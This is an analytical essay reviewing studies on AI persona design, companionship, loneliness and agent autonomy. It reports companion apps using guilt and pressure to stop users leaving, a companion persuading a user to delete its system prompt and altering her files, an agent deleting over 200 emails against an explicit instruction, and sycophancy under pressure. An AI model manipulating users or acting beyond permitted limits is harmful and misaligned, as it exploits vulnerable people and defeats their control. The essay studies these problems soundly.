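Sadness increased the performance loss from warmth by about 60%. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference. The last row comes from a separate analysis in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points, so it isn't perfectly comparable with the other rows. Still, emotion seems to add little once the user has stated a false belief.

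This is good evidence that what users say about their state can change the effect of a persona. Warmth training still increased errors on average in every row, though by less for calm users, so the effect changed in size but not direction. A group could do better with the warm version only on another outcome, such as how people felt afterwards or whether they followed good advice. The experiment had no human users, so it couldn't measure either.

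Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an average effect of 7.0 points. In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without extra training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

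The first release, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included cold training on only two models and described the gap as nearly doubling when users were sad. The published version adds GPT-4o to the cold-training test and has a more cautious title.

### Whether warmth is to blame

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the damage comes mainly from fine-tuning on this kind of conversation, whatever its tone. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three small models on it, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. Accuracy fell by about 6 points either way, averaged over their results for TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

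That is a serious objection, but it doesn't refute the Oxford result. Shi and colleagues used models with around 8 billion parameters, and any fine-tuning may harm small models more, as the drop for Llama-8b suggests. In the larger Oxford models, cold training on the same conversations did little harm. But a cold style could itself make a model more accurate, which would hide damage done by the data. The obvious next experiment is to train the larger models on the original replies, with no change of tone.

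Shi and colleagues also put questions inside sad, angry, happy or desperate messages. The warm versions did not consistently lose more accuracy than the originals, as we would expect if warm training made models generally more sensitive to emotion. On medical reasoning, the warm Llama model's accuracy fell from 53% to 49%, while the original's fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of an answer. These warm versions had trained on a different dataset, chosen to resemble the tests, and the figures combine all four emotions, so they don't directly replicate the result for sadness.

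Warmth did lower scores on one measure, MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. With the dataset that resembled the tests, training for warmth on every topic lowered honesty scores for all three models, from 50% to 27% for Llama, 31% to 22% for Qwen3 and 68% to 55% for DeepSeek-R1. Models trained to vary their tone by topic and reserve warmth for emotional support scored 42%, 51% and 62% respectively.

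Warmth therefore doesn't have to make a model less reliable, and careful training helps. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports another method that made every tested model warmer and safer, though it modestly reduced their general knowledge. I think a company can probably build a warm assistant that is still accurate, but it shouldn't assume it has done so without testing the model on users who are upset and mistaken. Most of these experiments used models well behind the current ones, so the size of the problem today may be quite different.

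### What people gain from a persona

Warm training makes replies more supportive. In Shi and colleagues' larger dataset, it raised a judge model's scores for answers to mental health questions by about a quarter for Llama and DeepSeek-R1, but hardly changed them for Qwen3, which had started highest. Training on the original replies lowered the scores for all three. Someone who finds a neutral assistant off-putting might keep talking to a more supportive one, although the judge's scores don't measure whether anyone felt better.

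Evidence from users suggests that the best role for a chatbot depends on the person. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a study by Nißen and colleagues (2022), in which particular demographic groups felt more affection for a health chatbot, and were more willing to use it again, when it acted as a peer instead of an expert. The groups may well differ only in how much they benefit, since those that don't warm to a peer aren't necessarily worse off with one. People may also like a chatbot more without getting better health advice from it.

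Role-play is also useful for practice. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues (2026), who report that practising with language models improves people's empathic communication. This benefit differs from comfort because users can apply what they learn with other people. It also doesn't require a consistently warm persona. Someone rehearsing a difficult conversation with their boss learns little from a simulated boss who agrees to everything, so the character should be difficult and any feedback should be honest.

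### Companions that people build themselves

Some users go beyond preset personas and build or modify their own AI companions. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had done this with models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Nine described their companion as a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience before they started.

All ten kept their own files about the companion, themselves or the relationship, to carry the persona from one session to the next. Nine let the companion send the first message, and nine gave it tools for acting outside the chat, such as editing files or making purchases. Five stored the persona separately so that it could run on different models. This protects users, who don't control the model their persona depends on. One woman's companion stopped interpreting its memories and expressing itself in familiar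 ways. She suspected that the underlying model had changed, tried to fix the companion, and eventually put the system aside for a while.

Understanding how their companions worked did not make the relationships feel less real to participants. One had set a timer that activated her companion, which then looked up a school she had once mentioned regretting not attending. Although she had set the timer, she described the search as "something he decided at that moment". Another created a file for her companion's wishes after she began to see it as a partner.

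The claimed relationship also influenced decisions about safety. One woman deleted much of her system prompt at what she called her companion's "strong suggestion", because it had described the prompt as too controlling. Another would not point a camera at herself, even if the footage stayed on her own machine, but said she might consider placing one elsewhere if her companion strongly requested it. Participants kept some limits. One required confirmation before any spending, and another restricted her companion to read-only access, but only after it had done damage by changing files on her computer.

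Feng and colleagues also read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four ordinary assistants. The two kinds had similar mechanisms but used them differently. GAIA, an assistant, keeps its own guesses out of its record of the user. Miru, a companion, stores the model's impressions of the user, and its prompt describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. An unwanted reminder from an assistant is merely unhelpful, but the researchers point out that turning down a companion that says it was thinking of you can feel like rejecting someone.

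Some developers enforce a limit in code, while others only include it as an instruction in the prompt. Users cannot tell which by talking to the companion. The researchers did not run any of the programs, so these findings cover what the developers wrote, not how often the programs go wrong.

### A romantic partner for an isolated adult and for a 15-year-old

Romantic personas seem the most intuitive example of a feature that helps some users and harms others. They may give an isolated adult company they would otherwise lack, but a 15-year-old may form expectations of partners from a persona they can summon on demand and rewrite.

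Feng and colleagues' interviews show that some adults value these relationships and put a lot of work into them. The study did not measure wellbeing, so it doesn't show that the relationships made anyone better off. The researchers also recruited people who had sustained a relationship with their companion, so the sample probably excludes anyone who tried it, felt worse and stopped. A lonely person has more to gain from company, and perhaps more to lose if the companion takes time from other people. Whether it does depends on how use develops over weeks.

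We can learn very little about 15-year-olds from the interviews, because these women had chosen their companion's permissions and could withdraw them, while a teenager using a commercial app gets whatever persona and limits the operator has set. The women knew that they were talking to an AI but still felt that the companion was somebody. If the same is true of younger users, a reminder that the partner isn't human may not protect a teenager much.

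To establish a reversal, researchers would need to compare a romantic persona with an otherwise identical friendly one in both age groups, using the same outcome measure, such as loneliness after several months. Randomly assigning a romantic persona to 15-year-olds would be hard to justify. But the case for keeping minors away from romantic personas, as some companies already try to do, doesn't depend on the result of such an experiment. Sexual role-play with a child would be wrong even if the child enjoyed it and felt less lonely. For adults, the experiment seems feasible and worth running, because researchers could remove the persona's claim to be a romantic partner while keeping its warmth and memory.

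### A blunt persona for a professional and for someone in despair

The evidence is better for bluntness, although it comes from simulated users. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user pressured the model over five messages. A judge model scored sycophancy in 390 scenarios and, in another 110, whether the replies acknowledged what the user had shared about their feelings and situation. I'll call a reply that fails the second test a cold reply. In the paper's example, a user who believes the Earth is flat has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply would reject the belief and still respond to the humiliation.

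With an ordinary prompt, the eight models were often sycophantic and, except for Grok 4.6, rarely cold. When a prompt told them to put accuracy first, all of them became less sycophantic but colder, and the increase in coldness was significant for five. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophantic failure fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its rate of cold failure rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic failure fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and its rate of cold failure rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

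A rough calculation shows how the same prompt could help one person and harm another. Let *a* be the drop in sycophantic failures, *b* the rise in cold ones, and *w* how bad a cold failure is compared with a sycophantic one. The blunt prompt is better on balance if

*a* > *w* × *b*.

For Gemini, *a* is 57.0 points and *b* is 36.3, so bluntness is better unless a cold failure is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a sycophantic one. For GPT-6 Astra, the threshold is 1.7. These thresholds are only a guide, because the two rates come from different scenarios. A confident professional who wants to find the flaws in a business plan has expressed no distress for the reply to ignore, so *b* is close to zero and bluntness is clearly better.

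For someone in despair, *w* could easily exceed 1.6, since a reply that ignores their distress might end the conversation. But sycophancy is also unusually dangerous for them, because the model might agree when they say that nothing will ever improve. The net effect could therefore be positive or negative, and we can't tell which from FIGS, because its scenarios cover everyday problems and its users are simulated.

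A prompt can reduce flattery while rarely making a model cold. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a third prompt that kept the rules about holding a position under pressure and added proportionate warmth. On the four models they tried, it cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, to 24.9% for Gemini, and produced at most 2 cold failures in 110 scenarios. They had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a model can avoid much of the harm from a blunt persona without working out in advance who is vulnerable, as long as it responds to what people tell it.

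Some users don't tell the assistant that they are struggling. ChatGPT's presets stay on until the user changes them, so someone can choose Cynical in a good week and still have it in a terrible one. OpenAI's sample replies suggest that the preset is gentler than its name. The Cynical reply about the unanswered message tells the user that the silence is not "a secret referendum on your worth as a human". But that user had admitted to being anxious. Someone in despair who asks only for help with a resignation letter gives the assistant much less evidence of their state.

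## Persistence: long conversations and an assistant that is always there

Persistence affects how many replies there are and when they come, unlike a persona, which affects what each reply is like. It includes long conversations, constant availability and messages the assistant sends first, and can also include attempts to keep the user from leaving.

Two trials help separate the effects of persistence from those of memory. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave half their participants a chatbot with memory of earlier chats and the other half one without. After a month, memory had made no difference to participants' emotional or social health. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, wiped the chat history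 after every conversation. People still felt slightly better understood by the chatbot over the weeks, so repeated contact seems to matter even when the chatbot keeps no record of earlier chats.

### What a month of regular use does

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so a holiday or the time of year could explain both changes.

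People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked to it more, so this result doesn't show that the extra time made anyone lonelier. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, far less than the hours a day in some of the psychiatric case reports.

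At average levels of use, people using ChatGPT with a neutral voice showed less compulsive use than people using it by text, but among heavy users the neutral-voice group showed more. The differences behind this apparent reversal were small, came from a large number of comparisons, and again depended on how long people chose to talk. The comparison was also between versions of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether either group would have been better off with no chatbot.

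Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran a larger trial with tighter control over the chatbot's behaviour. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, and others avoided one.

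The relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and raised their interest in future AI companionship by about the same amount. People who had talked to the chatbot only once showed no clear increase in that interest a month later, which suggests that repetition matters. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but the novelty wore off and the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth session.

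On average, relationship-seeking did not measurably improve participants' emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average effect in either direction. But the published results combine lonely and sociable participants, so they could hide opposite effects in the two groups.

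Kirk and colleagues did look at how individuals changed, and found that about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. Some of this is probably noise, since 14% showed the opposite pattern. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person developed this sign of dependency.

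In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or had no chatbot. Those with a sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, and Ibrahim and colleagues think comparing the two lowered their satisfaction.

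### What happens when people stop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, for two weeks in the treatment group and one day in the control group. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

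Even so, loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more among those who stopped for two weeks, and they saw more people in person. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16. Their mood and general wellbeing did not measurably change. When asked about their social lives, about 8% of the treatment group mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked a chatbot. An assistant that is always available may therefore reduce contact with other people even when people don't use it as a companion.

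The effect is small, and the trial has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. About 26% of the control group and 14% of the treatment group dropped out before the final survey. The researchers recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so the most attached users may be missing. Because the treatment blocked the whole assistant, the trial can't isolate the effect of constant availability.

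### Whether lonely people gain or lose

Several studies have found that AI companions relieve loneliness, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people who chatted with a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it, and less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the relief was comparable to that from talking to a human stranger.

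In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 students in their first term at university spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another first-year student, or writing a short journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The students who texted Sam felt better straight afterwards, as PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports, but these brief improvements did not produce a lasting one. The human pairs had the advantage of having briefly met in person beforehand.

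These findings are compatible, because a chatbot can make someone feel less alone for an evening and leave them just as lonely two weeks later. For older adults, the trials are too small to show much. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 people in total, and the confidence interval ran from a very large benefit to a very large harm.

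A purpose-built chatbot did better. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to group therapy, a waiting list, or Kai, a chatbot that offers open conversation and exercises drawn from several kinds of therapy. After 12 weeks, anxiety in the Kai group had improved by about 2 points on a 21-point scale relative to each of the other groups. More than half of this difference came from worsening anxiety in the other two groups.

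Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou for *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. Those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, but the more dependent users were lonelier than the less dependent ones.

The table shows how the results varied between groups of users in the four studies that compared them.

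| Study | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Stronger or weaker tendency to form attachments | People with a stronger tendency were lonelier after four weeks of use |
| Zhao and colleagues | Longer- or shorter-standing ChatGPT users | Giving up AI reduced loneliness more in longer-standing users; daily time made no difference |
| Shoshani and colleagues | More or less lonely students | Lonelier students improved more with Kai, and used it about twice as much |
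| Chen and colleagues | Fewer or more human ties (lower and upper quartile) | AI companionship went with 1.6 points less loneliness among those with fewer ties, and 0.7 points less among those with more |

None of these results establishes a reversal. For Chen and colleagues' respondents, the result differed between groups in size but not direction, and the same seems to be true of the students who used Kai. Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot helped or harmed either group, because all their participants used one. Zhao and colleagues' result comes closer to a reversal. If they measured length of use in standard deviations, as seems likely, the estimated effect of giving up AI on loneliness is −0.21 for people one standard deviation above the average and about zero for people one below. The assistant may therefore have made established users lonelier, but there is no sign that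 it made newer users less lonely.

The two trials that measured attachment produced results that seem to conflict. People with a strong tendency to form attachments did worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial, while students with insecure attachment did especially well with Kai. Heavy use was associated with more loneliness in the first trial, but in the second it statistically accounted for the extra improvement among vulnerable students. The trials used different measures of attachment and different outcomes, so the conflict may not be real. If it is, the difference between the products is a likely explanation. Kai guides people through exercises, and clinicians review conversations that its software flags for acute distress. A limit on use by lonely people might protect them from a general chatbot but deprive them of help from one like Kai.

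The only associations in opposite directions come from surveys of Character.AI users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing overall, but that use for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing, particularly when it was intensive. We would expect this pattern if persistence helped people who want entertainment and harmed people who want company, but also if unhappy people were more likely to seek company from a chatbot.

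Following people over time helps a little in separating cause from effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up a social relationship with chatbots had lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. But the researchers measured that time and the final wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't be sure which came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a separate year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to become lonelier, which suggests that the influence runs in both directions.

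A company could fairly easily run a better test by closing a companion app overnight for a random half of its users and comparing the effect on lonely and sociable people some months later.

### When the user says goodbye

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to prolong the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often this happens. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Two raters looked for replies that used guilt, neediness, curiosity or pressure to stop the user from going.

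| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure, 37%, is the average for the first five apps. Flourish is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras.

To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed for 42 seconds when it said it needed them, and 63 seconds when it pretended to grab their arm. Curiosity and anger helped explain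 the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who replied to a manipulative farewell, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute of conversation does little harm, and the experiment didn't compare lonely users with others. The tactic may reach heavy users more often, though. In real chat logs from other chatbots, De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, but in more than half of the longest ones.

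It is hard to think of a user who benefits from a chatbot that manipulates them into staying when they try to say goodbye. A company can therefore remove these manipulative replies for everyone, without working out who is vulnerable, and the companion app Flourish does without them. Constant availability is different, since it may be valuable to someone who is awake and frightened at 3 a.m.

Messages that the assistant sends first are harder to judge, because none of these trials tested them separately. CareCall also contacts users first, but its weekly calls are short, so an assistant can be designed to start conversations without refusing to end them.

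### Why safeguards can fail in long conversations

A long conversation gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it responds dangerously to one risky message in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous reply to *n* risky messages is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 2% for 20 messages and 39% for 500. This happens even if the safeguards work as well on the last message as on the first.

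Safeguards may also get weaker as a conversation grows. A model writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and the company's instructions become a smaller share of that text. If the model has agreed with the user 50 times, the text is largely a record of agreement, and more agreement is a natural continuation. A delusion can also develop in small steps, so that no single message looks alarming next to the one before. And once a conversation is too long for the model to take in, the system has to shorten or drop the oldest part, which may be where the user first mentioned suicide.

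It is unclear how much each of these mechanisms contributes. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated transcripts made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable, which suggests that length alone can have an effect, but the transcripts did not clearly do this to every model.

Developers can make long conversations safer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that the company's latest models are over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. OpenAI based the test on real-world scenarios chosen because they were especially likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in ordinary long conversations should be lower. Its published results for long conversations cover requests for instructions on self-harm or suicide, and the newer model's safety holds up better as the conversation goes on.

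The announcement doesn't specify whether the figure applies to single replies or whole conversations. If a model handles 95% of risky messages well and its errors are independent, a conversation with ten such messages will contain at least one bad reply about 40% of the time. If the figure applies to whole conversations, under 5% of them will contain a bad reply. OpenAI also designed the test and decided what counted as a good reply. That isn't always obvious, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The models in the test are more than a year old, and current ones may do better or worse.

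### Two lawsuits

A California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2026. According to Law360's summary, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, he alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, which drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He blames a lack of safeguards. These are his claims, not a court's findings, and the summary does not include a response from OpenAI.

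Someone in a manic episode may sleep very little, and an assistant will answer all night when friends have gone to bed. The same availability could be harmless or useful to that person a month later. If that happened here, the feature's effect changed for a single user, but the summary doesn't describe how the man used ChatGPT when he was well. The chat logs could contain evidence of that, of how long the conversations ran, and of whether the replies got worse as they went on. The trials are little help in judging his case. The one with the clearest benefits, Shoshani and colleagues' test of Kai, excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders.

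In the other suit, filed in November 2026, parents in North Carolina sued Google over their 13-year-old daughter's conversations with Gemini on a school-issued Chromebook. Love (2026), in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, reports that according to the complaint she came to confide in the study tool, exchanging thousands of messages with it, many about anxiety, depression and methods of suicide. She often used AI Mode, a feature of Google Search. The conversations had gone on for months when the school alerted her parents. Google did not immediately respond to Love's request for comment. In the week of the report, Google moved to turn AI tools off by default for school pupils' accounts.

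A school account gave Google good evidence that the user was a child, but much weaker evidence that she would ask only about schoolwork, especially when she could reach the assistant through an ordinary search page at any hour.

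## Agentic autonomy: acting without asking, for experts and for people who cannot check

A chatbot's bad financial advice does no damage until someone follows it, but an agent with access to the user's account can move the money itself. That access also makes agents useful, because paying a bill saves the user more time than explaining how to pay it. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love this kind of help but wouldn't give the agents now on sale, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, access to his email or bank details.

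### From suggesting to reporting afterwards

Autonomy is a scale. At the low end, the assistant suggests an action and the user carries it out. Higher up, the assistant carries it out once the user approves. At the top, it acts alone and reports later. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes one of the many positions in between, in which the user hands over a task with a clear goal and constraints, stays near enough to interrupt, and relies mainly on evidence such as passing tests.

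The approver can also be a program. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, on most individual and team plans, a classifier would check each action instead. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

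Whether more autonomy helps someone probably depends on whether they can check the agent's work, whether they can undo its actions, and whether they will later stand by what they want now. An accountant can let an agent prepare a tax return and spot the mistakes, but someone who has never filed one may not learn of a mistake until the tax office tells them.

### What an approval step catches

People let an agent act without approval more often as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's measurements from early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to 9%. Anthropic thinks new users rarely interrupt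 because they already approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but experience here is measured in sessions, not programming skill, and people whose agent caused problems early on may never have reached 750 sessions. Anthropic also cautions, in a text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that part of the change may just be users adjusting a default setting that required them to approve every action.

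More recent data suggest that users caught few problems when asked for approval. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, though most of those requests were probably harmless. Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% when it came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

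The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own files, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, the gap is very large. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because the plan is dangerous, but they are evidently reading the plans. Asking users once about the plan may therefore be more useful than asking them many times about its steps.

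A simple calculation shows when an approval step is worth having. Suppose a share *p* of the agent's actions are wrong, the user's review catches a share *c* of those, each wrong action does damage *D*, and the user can later undo a share *r* of the damage. Asking for approval then saves, on average,

*p* × *c* × (1 − *r*) × *D*

per action. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the damage is $500 and permanent, and the user catches 13.6% of errors, each request saves about 7 cents. Answering it takes 10 seconds, which costs about 8 cents for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, so the request isn't quite worth making. If the damage is $20,000, it saves $2.72 and clearly is.

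*c* is lowest for people who can't judge the work. A rule that makes the agent ask them first gives them little protection, because they can't tell whether to approve. They would be better protected by limiting *D*, for example with a small account balance, or by raising *r*, for example with a deleted-items folder.

Some people also need more time or effort to answer an agent's requests. Someone who types with a switch or by moving their eyes may need a minute for each request, which costs 50 cents at the same hourly rate. Someone who handles a disabled relative's benefits, insurance and appointments may have dozens of forms to fill in and little energy for supervising an agent. By this arithmetic, both have more to gain than most people from an agent that doesn't ask. Anthropic reports that business customers who chose to adopt auto mode produced about 25% more code changes, but we can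 infer little from that about how much time an agent saves a disabled person.

### Users who can check the work and users who can't

The Kenyan trial is the best evidence that an assistant can help or harm users depending on how well they can judge its output, but its assistant only gave advice. The evidence on agents comes mostly from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each developer completed per month.

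Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though some of that rise may not have come from AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for company-wide changes, and estimated a gain of about 46%. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

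Adopting AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the more senior "staff" engineers, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. But the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

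Despite this, developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes than before. Software companies' other protections may explain this. Tests catch some errors, and developers can usually restore an earlier version of the code, so in the formula *r* is high even when *c* is low. But reversals are a crude measure and would miss defects that surface years later. Everyone in the study was also a professional with colleagues to ask, so similar gains for junior and senior staff don't show how a complete beginner would do.

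In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, and randomly gave them either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Those with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but afterwards did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked.

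Students who knew more about web programming made better games with the chatbot. With the agent, beginners made games as good as experts' but understood their own games less well. Making a good game with the agent therefore did not depend on being able to check its code, and a teacher or employer who saw only the finished game could not tell whether the student could find a fault in it.

How students reviewed the agent's edits also seemed to matter. Those who set edits to be accepted automatically got 62% of the comprehension questions right, and those who approved each file separately got 78%. But these groups had only six and seven students, and those who approved each file had started out knowing more. They still understood their code less well than the average student who used the chatbot.

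### What delegation does to learning

If people learn less when they delegate, they may be less able to check the next piece of work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. The developers with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower than the others on a quiz taken without AI. The quiz included finding errors in code, which a supervisor of an agent also has to do.

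The developers who used AI followed six patterns. In the three where they kept thinking about the problem, such as by asking for explanations, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the three where they relied on the assistant to write or fix the code, average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. But the developers chose their own way of working, and the less engaged ones might have learned less anyway.

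Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite average result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed some of them to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

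Most of the students who used AI had it explain things. The gain faded for those who had it write for them, but they were only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people. A much larger set of trials fits the same pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that Liu and colleagues studied 1,222 participants and found that AI help improved performance while people had it and harmed performance once it was gone, mostly for those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

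The average effect therefore seems to depend on how many people delegate. Apart from the web game, these experiments used chatbots, which let the user ask for either an explanation or the finished work. An agent produces the finished work by default, so it will probably lead more people to delegate, which is how they learn least.

Getting more done while learning less is a trade-off rather than a reversal, and a user can reasonably accept it. A developer who will never use that library again loses little, but a student loses more, as does anyone who will have to supervise the agent at the same task next year.

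### Actions that are hard to undo

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. This time, it deleted more than 200 emails. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Yue says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

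The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction, which shortens a session that has grown too long. The entry describes an attempt to delete emails, not a completed deletion. All of these accounts rest on Yue's own posts.

Of the three variables, the one that caused the harm was whether she could undo the action. Yue was as able as anyone to judge a list of emails to delete, and she never changed her mind about wanting to see it first. Her expertise didn't help because the agent didn't show her the list. If it had been able to archive emails but not delete them, the same error would have been a nuisance. Her instruction was also only text in the agent's context, whereas a permission enforced in code would have survived compaction. If her email service keeps deleted messages for a few weeks, as many do, the loss may have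 been smaller than it seems.

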